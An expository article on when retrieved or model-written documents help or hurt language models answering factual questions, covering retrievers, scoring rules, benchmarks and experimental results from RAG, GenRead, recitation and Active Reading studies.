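# When Retrieved Documents Help and When They Hurt a Language Model's Answers

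## Readers, retrievers and the two sources of an answer

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a factual question on any subject, such as "Who was the producer of The Cocoanuts?", when the person asking supplies no document that contains the answer. The answer should be short, usually a name, date, number or place, so that someone can check it against a reference answer. A large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict missing or following words, can produce such an answer in two ways. It can draw on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call what a model can recall from its weights its parametric knowledge. The model can also use relevant text that a search system finds and adds to the prompt, the input from which the model writes. Engineers usually call this second method retrieval-augmented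 generation.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared answering from a model's weights alone to a closed-book exam, and answering with access to outside text to an open-book one. In both cases, the reader is the model that writes the answer. The retriever is the search system, and passages are the short pieces of text it returns.

### One question by two routes

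*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a question set that includes a question about who produced *The Cocoanuts*, a 1929 Marx Brothers film. The reference answer is Walter Wanger. The paper's appendix shows how GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered the question with and without retrieved documents.

On the closed-book route, the prompt contains only the question and a cue to answer. The reader computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), adds one token to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. GPT-3, for example, wrote that Florenz Ziegfeld had produced The Cocoanuts. The answer is wrong but plausible, because Ziegfeld was a Broadway producer in the same years, and nothing in its wording suggests a guess.

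The open-book route needs a document collection. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, prepared one that many later experiments copied. They took the English Wikipedia of December 2018, removed tables and infoboxes, and cut the remaining text into about 21 million passages of 100 words, each with the article's title in front. For each question, a retriever ranks the passages by score and keeps the top k, where k may be 1 or 100. The system puts these into the prompt beside the question, and the reader writes its answer as before, except that every probability also depends on the passages. For The Cocoanuts, with k set to 1, the retriever returned a passage that names Wanger as the film's uncredited producer, and GPT-3 then gave the right name.

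The two runs used the same weights and differed only in the prompt. How a reader can answer depends on its type. Karpukhin and colleagues used an extractive reader, which could only select a stretch of words in a retrieved passage as its answer. A generative reader such as GPT-3 writes freely, so it can copy from the passage, answer from its weights, or combine the two.

### Matching words and matching vectors

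The older way to score a passage is to look for the question's words in it. BM25, the standard formula of this type, adds up a contribution for each question word that the passage contains. A rare word such as "Cocoanuts" adds far more than a common one such as "producer". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula lowers the scores of long passages because they contain more words. The method needs no training, and an index that lists the passages containing each word keeps it fast.

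BM25 cannot match different words that mean the same thing. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage saying that the actor Sala Baker is best known for playing the villain Sauron. The passage answers the question, but "bad guy" and "villain" have no word in common, so the most important match adds nothing to the passage's BM25 score.

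Dense retrieval compares meanings instead, or at least a learned approximation of them. A neural network called an encoder turns a text into an embedding vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (768 of them in this case), and training arranges the vectors so that a question lands close to the passages that answer it. Karpukhin and colleagues used one encoder, $E_Q$, for questions and another, $E_P$, for passages, and scored each pair by the dot product of the two vectors:

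$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It can compute all the passage vectors in advance, so when a question arrives, it only has to encode the question and look up the passages with the highest totals.

Each training example contains a question, one passage $p^+$ that answers it and several passages $p^-_j$ that do not. Training lowers the quantity

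$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

which shrinks as the right passage's score pulls ahead of the rest. Much depends on the choice of wrong passages. A random passage, drawn without regard to the question, is easy to tell apart from a gold passage, one known to contain and support the answer. A hard negative is more instructive: it resembles the question closely enough for a retriever to pick it, but does not answer it. Karpukhin and colleagues obtained theirs from BM25, by taking highly ranked passages that lacked the answer. A working retriever's mistakes tend to be of this kind too, since it selects passages for their resemblance to the question.

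The usual measure of a retriever is recall@k, the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer. (Karpukhin and colleagues call it top-k retrieval accuracy.) It doesn't involve a reader, and it never falls as k grows. It is also a lenient measure, because a passage often counts as containing the answer if the reference answer appears anywhere in its text. Another PopQA question asks who produced the film The Faculty, and the reference answer is Robert Rodriguez. The retriever found a passage that introduces Rodriguez as the film's director. The passage counts as a hit because it includes his name, whether or not it helps answer the question.

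### How facts get into the weights, and why some are missing

Language models learn facts as a by-product of predicting text. T5, the Google model that Roberts and colleagues tested, was trained to fill gaps. It received sentences such as "President Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January 1882" with pieces cut out, and training adjusted its weights to make the missing pieces more probable. Most current models predict the next token instead, but facts enter their weights in much the same way. Roberts and colleagues pointed out that this kind of training does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, and provides no direct way to correct or delete one later.

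In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, into the training text of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model. After each training step, they measured the probability the model gave to key phrases from those passages. Each exposure raised the probability, which then fell as training continued on other text. The share of the gain that remained fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of steps since the last exposure doubled. A fact that appears often therefore builds up probability until the model can produce it. Chang and colleagues infer that a fact that appears too rarely loses each gain before its next appearance, and that longer training on the same mix of text would not help.

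This fits the earlier finding in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) that a model's accuracy on a question is tied to the number of training documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. Frequency makes a model more likely to learn a fact but doesn't guarantee it. In the training runs in *LMEnt* (2025), models lost some very common facts during training and learned some rare ones.

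A model can also store only a limited amount of knowledge in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates of roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter, which would give a model with a billion parameters room for 250 to 500 megabytes.

A model can also fail to recall a fact that is stored in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests storage and recall separately. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when shown the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as known only if the model can usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them reversed. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In the strongest of the 13 models tested,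 nearly all the facts were encoded, and most of the remaining errors were failures of recall, especially for obscure facts and reversed questions. Letting a model write out intermediate reasoning before answering helped it recall some of these facts. All the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text, so the results probably overstate how well models do on less well-covered material. Still, they suggest that many wrong answers about obscure subjects, which earlier work attributed to missing knowledge, are failures of recall.

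A model's knowledge also goes out of date, because its training text stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Developers seldom extend the cutoff of an existing model because, according to *LMLagBench* (2025), further training is impractical for large models and can damage what the model has already learned. The real cutoff is often hard to establish, even when a developer declares one. A model trained on newer text may still give outdated answers. Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 in July 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested models on addresses affected by the change. Most of the models that had learned about the reform still tended to name the old province unless the question included a date. Much of the appeal of retrieval is that replacing a document in a collection is far easier than retraining a model. But Phan and Nguyen note that collections also contain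 pages from both before and after the reform.

### Scoring an answer

Comparing the two routes requires a rule for deciding whether an answer is right. Four rules are in common use, and the same answer can be right under one and wrong under another.

Exact match and token F1 come from *SQuAD*, a reading-comprehension test by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016). Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the"; common versions also ignore capitalization. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. A looser rule, which *When Not to Trust Language Models* applies to PopQA, accepts any output that contains a reference answer. The fourth rule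 asks another language model to judge the answer, given the question and the reference.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides a good test case, the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The table gives scores for two possible answers.

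| Score | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Reference contained in the answer | 1 | 1 |
| Grading by a model | incorrect | correct |

The answer that adds a wrong player has six words, two of them in the reference, so $P$ is one third, $R$ is 1 and $F_1$ is 0.5. The fully correct sentence gets a lower $F_1$ because it is longer. Only the grading model correctly distinguishes the two answers. It also has a third verdict, "not attempted", for a reader that declines to answer.

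String comparison also fails in more ordinary ways. It rejects "September 8, 2010" when the reference is "8 September 2010", an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023). Roberts and colleagues found that exact match rejected "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" because the reference was "Kate Mulgrew". They expected such errors to hurt open-book systems less. A reader with a Wikipedia passage in its prompt can copy the passage's wording, which often matches the reference, while a closed-book reader phrases the answer its own way. Comparing systems by exact match alone is therefore somewhat biased towards retrieval.

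Grading models have a different weakness. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared them with human judges and found that they accepted long, fluent answers with invented details. The risk looks small for short answers, since Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded answers by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

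### The question sets

Five sets of questions supply most of the evidence on retrieval:

- Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google's search engine, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles.
- TriviaQA collects trivia questions from quiz websites.
- PopQA has about 14,000 questions built by template from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and records how many page views each subject gets.
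- HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- SimpleQA, the set that Wei and colleagues built, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time.

The way questions were chosen affects what each dataset can show. Natural Questions leans towards well-known subjects, which suits closed-book readers, while PopQA deliberately includes obscure ones. SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, so low closed-book scores on it are partly by design. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions after removing duplicates and faulty reference answers.

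### When a passage displaces a fact

PopQA also asks for the occupation of Michael Shelley, and the reference answer is singer-songwriter. GPT-3 answered correctly closed-book. The retriever then returned a passage about another Michael Shelley, an applied mathematician who models problems in physics and biology, and with that passage in the prompt, GPT-3 answered "mathematician". This is an override, because the passage led the reader to drop a correct remembered answer. The question is flawed because two men share the name, but people do ask questions like it.

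The reader had produced Walter Wanger's name in the same way. In both cases the passage matched the name in the question and stated a fact of the right type, and the reader answered from it. That gave the right answer for the film and the wrong one for the singer. Always answering from the model's weights would have reversed these results. Retrieval improves accuracy on a given set of questions only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

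## No passages, retrieved passages and self-written passages compared

Added passages usually raise average accuracy. The gain ranges from more than 40 percentage points to almost nothing, and a poor search can leave a reader worse off than no search at all. Two rates determine the result. Of the questions a reader gets wrong closed-book, the correction rate is the share it gets right with passages. Of the questions it gets right closed-book, the loss rate is the share it gets wrong with passages. If $C$ is the closed-book accuracy, $g$ the correction rate and $l$ the loss rate, the open-book accuracy is

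$$A = C + (1-C)\,g - C\,l$$

Passages therefore help on average only if $g/l$ is greater than $C/(1-C)$. A reader that answers 20% of questions correctly without passages gains even when its loss rate is three times its correction rate, but one that answers 80% correctly needs a correction rate more than four times its loss rate. The same search system can raise a weak reader's accuracy while lowering a strong reader's.

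### Small readers with search against a large model without it

In 2020 several research groups compared answering with and without retrieved passages on the same question sets. For the closed-book approach, Roberts and colleagues trained T5 further on pairs of questions and answers, then tested it on questions alone. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose with model size, from 25.9% with 220 million parameters to 32.6% with 11 billion. Extra training, in which T5 had to restore missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, helped most on TriviaQA, where it raised the largest model's accuracy from 42.3% to 51.0%.

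On the open-book side, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained a retriever and a reader together. They hid names and dates in ordinary text, let the retriever find passages, and had the reader fill the gaps. For a text $x$ with a gap, the system gives each possible filling $y$ the probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z,x)$$

Here $z$ is a retrieved passage, $p(z\mid x)$ is the weight the retriever gives it, and $p(y\mid z,x)$ is the reader's probability for the filling given that passage. Training raises a passage's score if the right filling is more probable with that passage than its weighted average probability across the retrieved passages, and lowers the score otherwise.

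In one example from Guu and colleagues, the model has to fill in the missing word "Fermat" in a sentence explaining that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT, an earlier Google model without retrieval, gave the word a probability of about $10^{-14}$. REALM gave it a probability of almost 1 when provided with a passage that calls 257 a Fermat prime. Guu and colleagues also added an empty passage to each retrieved set, so that the model could learn to favour it when it didn't need retrieved text.

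Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) used a similar sum in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system, RAG, joined Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever, DPR, to a generative reader with 400 million parameters. The table gives exact-match scores.

| System | Passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | none | 32.6 | 42.3 |
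| The same T5 after the extra training | none | 34.8 | 51.0 |
| DPR's extractive reader | from BM25 | 32.6 | 52.4 |
| DPR's extractive reader | from DPR | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| REALM | from its own retriever | 40.4 | not tested |
| RAG | from DPR, trained further | 44.5 | 56.8 |

A T5 variant of the same size scored up to a point higher than the second row. On a separate TriviaQA test set, RAG led T5 by 68.0% to 60.5%. REALM achieved its lead with about a thirtieth of the parameters of the largest T5. But a small reader needed a good retriever to outperform T5. With BM25 passages, the extractive reader only matched the plain 11-billion-parameter T5 on Natural Questions, and switching to dense retrieval added nine points.

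These scores come from systems that differ in size and training, so they do not isolate the effect of the passages. The extractive reader could not have answered at all without passages. Exact-match scoring also favours the open-book systems. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's rejected answers to Natural Questions by hand and judged only 62% to be real errors. When they corrected for this and left out unanswerable questions, T5's score rose to 57.8%. The same check would have raised the open-book scores too, though probably by less, so the scoring method may account for part of the gap.

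RAG's reader used what it had learned in training as well as the retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, it answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer, whereas an extractive reader would score zero on those questions. Lewis and colleagues also saw its reliance on passages change within a single title. As RAG wrote a quiz clue that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, one passage strongly influenced the word "Sun", but RAG generated the rest of the title without relying on any particular passage.

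### The same reader with different passages

GPT-3 and its successors can answer questions with or without a passage in the prompt, using the same weights, so an experiment can vary the passage and nothing else. In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) did this by giving InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, either one document per question or none. The last row of the table is for documents that InstructGPT wrote.

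| Document in the prompt | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 57.5 |
| Wikipedia, found by BM25 | 19.7 | 52.2 |
| Wikipedia, found by Contriever | 18.0 | 51.3 |
| Wikipedia, found by DPR | 29.1 | 53.8 |
| Web page, found by Google | 28.8 | 58.8 |
| Written by InstructGPT | 28.0 | 59.0 |

On TriviaQA, InstructGPT answered more than half the questions correctly without a passage. Adding a passage from any of the three Wikipedia retrievers (BM25, Contriever and DPR) lowered its score by about 4 to 6 points, while Google search raised it by just over one point. On Natural Questions, DPR and Google each added about eight points. DPR had an advantage there because its training included questions from the same datasets. BM25 and Contriever, a dense retriever trained without such questions, lowered the score.

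The formula above implies that, at a closed-book accuracy of 20.9%, passages lower the average only if the loss rate is more than 3.7 times the correction rate. The BM25 passages did lower it, so they turned a large share of InstructGPT's few correct answers into wrong ones and corrected a much smaller share of the rest.

### Frontier models with a search tool

In current systems, the model writes its own queries, reads the results, and can search again before it answers, rather than relying on one pasted passage. The best open-book scores have risen a great deal. In 2022, the best retrieval systems scored roughly 60% on *RealTimeQA*, a test on current news that began that year. According to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the top chatbots now reach about 95% on questions written from each day's news, though GPT-5 missed about one in seven.

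Closed-book scores have risen as well. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 models on one set of closed-book questions and a separate set that allowed search. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% closed-book and 83.8% with search, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%. The smaller GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% and 67.9%.

These pairs don't measure the gain from search, because the two sets contain different questions. The closed-book set has 2,104 questions about single facts that Wikipedia supports, and Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five open-weight models had all failed. Most of the 1,884 search questions require several steps. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers who competed at the 1960 Olympics. Cheng and colleagues also removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Gemini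 3 Pro would probably score well below 76.4% on the search set without searching, so search probably adds more than seven points. Cheng and colleagues give one direct comparison, on a group of two-step questions before the Gemini 2.5 Flash filter was applied. Gemini models of the time answered 30% of them with search off and 38% with search on.

Some of the apparent gain from search may also come from models answering questions they would otherwise decline. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the closed-book questions and was right on about half of those it attempted. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) found the same pattern with multiple-choice questions chosen to lie outside the models' knowledge. Without search, the models scored between 19% and 39% overall, but between 69% and 79% on the questions they answered.

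Experiments published in 2026 gave models the same questions with and without search. The most capable model tested was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested it on facts that change quickly. It answered 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, but two other tools, Tavily and DuckDuckGo, lowered its score to 41.0% and 36.1%. The smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B improved with all three tools, but its best score was only 42.4%.

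On specialist questions, the gain from retrieval depended on what the model already knew. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested two models on 250 questions about fusion physics, first closed-book and then with literature from each of two retrieval systems. GPT-5.4 improved only slightly, from 63.2 to 63.9 and 64.5. Gemma 4, a smaller model, rose from 34.7 to 48.5 and 49.4 and made serious physics errors less often. Retrieval closed about half the gap between the two models. The rest may reflect differences in reasoning that documents can't make up for. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), which covers many academic disciplines, web search raised the scores of five frontier models by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

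Gains are much larger when a model has learned an outdated version of a fact. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models checked claims about facts that had changed, and search raised their accuracy by 27 to 42 points, excluding refusals. Gains are also large on question sets built to require documents. In *IRB* (2026), GPT-5 scored 41.9% from memory and the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 11.4%. With passages, they scored 84.9% and 82.8%, which narrowed the gap between them from about 30 points to about 2.

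*CORTEX* (2026) measures the value of good documents separately from the difficulty of finding them. Its questions link facts from two documents in different fields. On one type of question, GPT-5.4 scored 47.2% closed-book and 96.1% when the prompt contained both gold documents. A single search of a pool of 6,000 candidates added 0.3 to 37.6 points, depending on which of eight models searched. Even with repeated searches, the models scored far lower than they did with the gold documents, which suggests that they could read the evidence well enough but often failed to find it.

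Search helps little when a model already knows the answers. The models in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* answered a second set of questions correctly 98.5% to 99.5% of the time without searching. At 99% accuracy, passages would have to correct wrong answers at 99 times the rate at which they spoil right ones to keep accuracy from falling. Search can also hurt on tests that are not about looking up facts. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that it lowered accuracy on *SafetyBench*, a multiple-choice safety test, and to a lesser extent on *BBQ*, a test of social bias.

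A score "with search" usually means only that a search tool was available. In *BlindToChange* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not search on more than half of the questions about demises. When Gemini searched, it answered 80.5% correctly. At a high effort setting, GPT-5.4 searched on 97.5% of these questions and became the most accurate model on them. An average over all questions therefore understates what search adds when a model uses it.

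### Passages that a model writes for itself

The last row of the InstructGPT table involves no search. Yu and colleagues call their method GenRead, short for generate-then-read. In the first step, the model receives the question with an instruction such as "Generate a background document to answer the given question." In the second, the same model receives its own document and the question, and writes a short answer. The underlying formula has the same form as REALM's:

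$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_i p(d_i\mid q)\,p(a\mid d_i,q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is an answer and $d_i$ is a possible document, but $p(d_i\mid q)$ is now the model's own probability of writing that document. Because it is infeasible to sum over all possible documents, GenRead uses only one, which the model writes by choosing the most probable token at each step.

Reading self-written documents raised InstructGPT's score from 57.5% to 59.0% on TriviaQA and from 20.9% to 28.0% on Natural Questions, about as much as Google search did. Self-written documents address the question directly. Yu and colleagues give the example of a question asking which city had Zeus as its patron god, for which the reference answer is Olympia. DPR's top passage said that the ancient Olympic Games took place at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia, which left the reader to infer the answer, while InstructGPT's document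 stated that Zeus was the patron god of Olympia. When retrieved and self-written documents both contained the right answer, a trained reader extracted it more often from the self-written ones.

A retriever can supply ten different passages, but a model that writes ten documents for one question tends to repeat itself. Yu and colleagues countered this with clustered prompts:

1. They obtain one document for every question in a training set, either from the model or from BM25.
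2. GPT-3 turns each pair of question and document into a vector of 12,288 numbers, and a standard algorithm sorts the vectors into as many clusters as they want documents.
3. For each cluster, they place five of its pairs in a prompt as examples, add the new question, and have the model write a document.

The model sees a different set of examples before writing each document, so the documents differ more in what they cover. Yu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Fusion-in-Decoder reader, which encodes each passage separately and combines them when it writes the answer, on ten documents per question. The reader scored an average of 2.2 points higher across three question sets with documents from clustered prompts than with documents from ordinary random sampling.

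On TriviaQA, the reader scored 71.6% with documents that InstructGPT wrote from clustered prompts, 70.1% with Google results and 66.3% with DPR passages. On Natural Questions, it scored 50.1% with DPR passages, 45.6% with the written documents and 45.0% with Google results. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap between the written documents and DPR mainly to questions whose answers depend on the date. The comparison favors the written documents in one respect, because InstructGPT was nearly 60 times the size of the reader and could supply facts that the reader had never stored. This transfer of knowledge does not occur when a model reads its own text.

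### Why writing helps recall without adding facts

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, developed a similar method and an explanation of why it works. A student asked for the tenth decimal of pi in a closed-book exam is unlikely to have read the sentence "the tenth decimal of pi is 5", but may have memorized 3.1415926535 and can recite it and count. Similarly, a language model learns from running text, so a bare question may be a poor cue for what it has learned. Reciting a passage is closer to its training, and the recited words then become part of the prompt for its answer.

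The prompt shows the model a few questions paired with relevant passages, and the model then recites a passage for a new question. It does this up to 20 times with some randomness, answers from each recitation separately, and takes the most common answer. The table compares this method's exact-match scores with those of retrieval on Natural Questions for two models, Google's UL2 and OpenAI's Codex.

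| Passage in the prompt | UL2, 20 billion parameters | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.16 | 31.45 |
| Recited from memory, 20 times | 14.16 | 35.84 |
| Top result from BM25 | 16.31 | 33.20 |
| Gold | 41.02 | 49.32 |

Recitation, in which the model writes its own passage from memory, beat BM25 retrieval for Codex, the stronger model, but lost to it for UL2. This would be expected if recitation can draw only on what the model learned in training. Both models scored far lower with either method than with the gold passage, which quadrupled UL2's score.

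Some of the gain may come from voting, since the closed-book row uses only one answer per question. A test on HotpotQA allows a fairer comparison. Google's PaLM scored 20.5% with a direct answer, 23.7% with a vote over 20 step-by-step answers, and 26.5% with a vote over 20 answers based on recited passages. Reciting passages therefore helped beyond the effect of voting.

Sun and colleagues also trained PaLM to name the Wikipedia section that might hold the answer before reciting the passage, to make the recitations more varied. This raised its score on Natural Questions from 28.7% to 32.2%, compared with 25.8% for direct answers.

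A self-written passage cannot give a model a fact that it has not learned. The model computes the passage from the question and its weights (plus some random choices), so every correct statement in it comes from the weights or from a lucky guess. Writing the passage can, however, help the model recall facts it has already learned. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models encode many more facts than they can recall, which suggests that there is much room for improvement. External text can also help recall. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a passage from the training data made small models 1.9 to 2.4 times as accurate on Natural Questions.

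On 21% of all TriviaQA questions, UL2 answered wrongly and none of its 20 recitations contained the right answer. On another 20%, at least one run produced the right answer but it lost the vote. The model recited the right answer but never gave it on only about 6% of questions. It therefore read its recitations fairly reliably, but it has no way to distinguish false ones from true ones. Yu and colleagues also warn that model-written documents can contain invented details and outdated facts, and may favour common names.

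### When written and retrieved passages disagree

The two kinds of passage fail on different questions, so giving a reader both seems sensible. Over three question sets, Yu and colleagues' trained readers scored on average 5.7 points higher with both kinds than with DPR passages alone, and 4.4 points higher than with model-written passages alone.

Models without such training do much worse when the retrieved and self-written passages disagree. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. For each question in Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the experimenters took the top Wikipedia passage from Contriever and had the model write a passage of about the same length. The model answered the question once from each passage. The experimenters kept only the questions where exactly one of the two answers was right and each answer appeared in the passage used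 to produce it. They then showed the model both passages in random order.

When only the self-written passage led to the right answer, the models scored between 71% and 95%. When only the retrieved passage did, they scored between 15% and 22%, even though each had answered those questions correctly from the retrieved passage alone.

According to the published counts for Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 1,120 questions correctly only with its own passage and 763 only with the retrieved passage. Given both passages, it answered 91.3% of the first group and 17.7% of the second correctly, or about 1,158 questions in total. Using only its own passages would have given 1,120 right answers, and always using the better passage would have given 1,883. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the smallest model, did worse with both passages than with its own alone, getting about 1,304 questions right instead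 of 1,423.

Models preferred written passages to retrieved ones even when the written passage contradicted their closed-book answer, so agreement with memory does not fully explain the preference. They also preferred passages written by other models, though usually less strongly. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* identifies two other causes. Written passages resemble the question more closely, and the preference was stronger where the difference in resemblance was greater. They are also complete pieces of text, while a retriever's 100-word passages often begin or end in the middle of a thought. Even with gold passages in place of Contriever's, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 followed its own wrong passage about 73% of the time.

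These results come from 2023 models and cover only the questions on which the passages conflict, roughly a fifth of each set. They do not contradict the gains that Yu and colleagues measured. Their reader was trained to use its documents on examples with known answers, whereas a prompted model has only its general training. The same preference for model-written text could matter for ordinary retrieval as models write more of the web.

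### Training the documents into the weights

A developer can try to teach a model the contents of documents in advance instead of placing them in the prompt. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model generate its own study material. For each document, the model first proposes ways to study it, such as paraphrasing it, linking its facts to related ones, or placing events on a timeline. It then applies each strategy separately to write new text, and the developer trains the model on that text.

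The test used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Without documents in its prompt, the model answered 7.4% correctly. Training it repeatedly on the relevant Wikipedia articles raised this only to 15.9%. Training on paraphrases raised it to 25.7%, and on generated questions and answers to 47.9%. With Active Reading it reached 66.3%, slightly above the 65.9% that the original model scored when its prompt included the documents containing the answers.

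The tie reflects the small model's weak reading as much as the benefit of training. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained to follow instructions, scored 90.6% with the same gold documents. The text therefore contained the answers to at least nine questions in ten, and the small model failed to extract many of them. On *FinanceBench*, which asks about companies' financial filings, training did much worse than giving even the small model the gold documents. Active Reading reached 26.8% over all questions, while the original model scored 44.4% with gold documents and the larger one 57.4%. On questions that only require finding a stated fact, training reached 66.2% and gold documents 84.7%. Training thus achieved about 78% of the gold-document score on those questions, compared with 60% over all questions. Lin and colleagues infer that documents in the prompt work better when a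 question also requires reasoning.

A gold document is a stricter standard than a retrieved one, because real retrievers often miss the right document. But Active Reading had a comparable advantage, since its training material came from the articles that held the answers. It also required generating about 4 billion words, more than a million for each test question. When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the training material, accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply. They recovered it by using a much higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step) and more ordinary training text.

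WikiExpert, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with that recipe on 1 trillion generated tokens covering all of Wikipedia, beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on closed-book factual questions. It would still need further training to reflect any later change to Wikipedia.

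## Which questions gain from retrieval and which lose

An average gain from retrieval gives little information about which questions are worth a search. Comparing the closed-book and open-book answers to each question gives four outcomes: right both times, corrected (right only with passages), lost (right only without them) and wrong both times. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports all four for GPT-3 (davinci-003) on PopQA, with the top passage from the retriever Contriever in the prompt. The last column gives recall@1 for each group.

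| Outcome | Closed-book | With a passage | Share of questions | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | right | right | 24% | 0.83 |
| Corrected | wrong | right | 17% | 0.88 |
| Lost | right | wrong | 10% | 0.14 |
| Wrong both ways | wrong | wrong | 49% | 0.11 |

GPT-3 answered 34% of the questions correctly closed-book and 41% with a passage. It was right both ways on 24% of the questions, only closed-book on 10%, and only with the passage on 17%. The passage therefore changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the questions, although accuracy rose by only seven points. Using the passage only when it helped would have raised accuracy to 51%, ten points higher than retrieving for every question.

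### The break-even point

Subtracting the closed-book accuracy $C$ from the earlier formula for open-book accuracy leaves the net change, where $g$ is again the correction rate and $l$ the loss rate:

$$\Delta = (1-C)\,g - C\,l$$

For GPT-3 on PopQA, $g$ is 17/66, or about 26%, and $l$ is 10/34, or about 29%. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and solving for $C$ gives the closed-book accuracy at which passages neither help nor hurt:

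$$C^{*} = \frac{g}{g+l}$$

Here that is about 47%. GPT-3's 34% lies below it, so the passages helped on average.

The rates $g$ and $l$ belong to one reader paired with one retriever, and both change when the reader does, so they can't establish that a model able to answer 60% of PopQA from memory would lose accuracy by reading passages. A stronger reader's remaining errors are mostly on harder questions, for which the retriever may also perform poorly. The stronger reader may also extract answers more reliably from good passages and be misled less often by bad ones.

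*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested current models on 783 questions about facts that were settled before the models' knowledge cutoffs. Each model answered every question once without web search and once with up to two optional searches. In runs from August 2026, search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 73.1% to 86.8%. Both models gained even though they started far above GPT-3's break-even point. GPT-5 must have corrected at least 62% of its errors, and more if search made any of its correct answers wrong. Part of the gain comes from the search tool, which is a much better retriever than the one in the PopQA experiment.

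### Whether the passage holds the answer

On PopQA, the retrieved passage contained the reference answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval corrected GPT-3's answer, but in only 14% of the cases where retrieval made a right answer wrong.

Multiplying each outcome's share by its recall shows how much of each of the two rates comes from questions where retrieval succeeded and how much from questions where it failed. *IRB* gives a similar breakdown for newer models, which read five documents per question.

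| Rate | GPT-3 on PopQA | GPT-4.1 on IRB | GPT-5 on IRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction rate when retrieval succeeds | 74% | 88% | 84% |
| Correction rate when retrieval fails | 4% | 53% | 54% |
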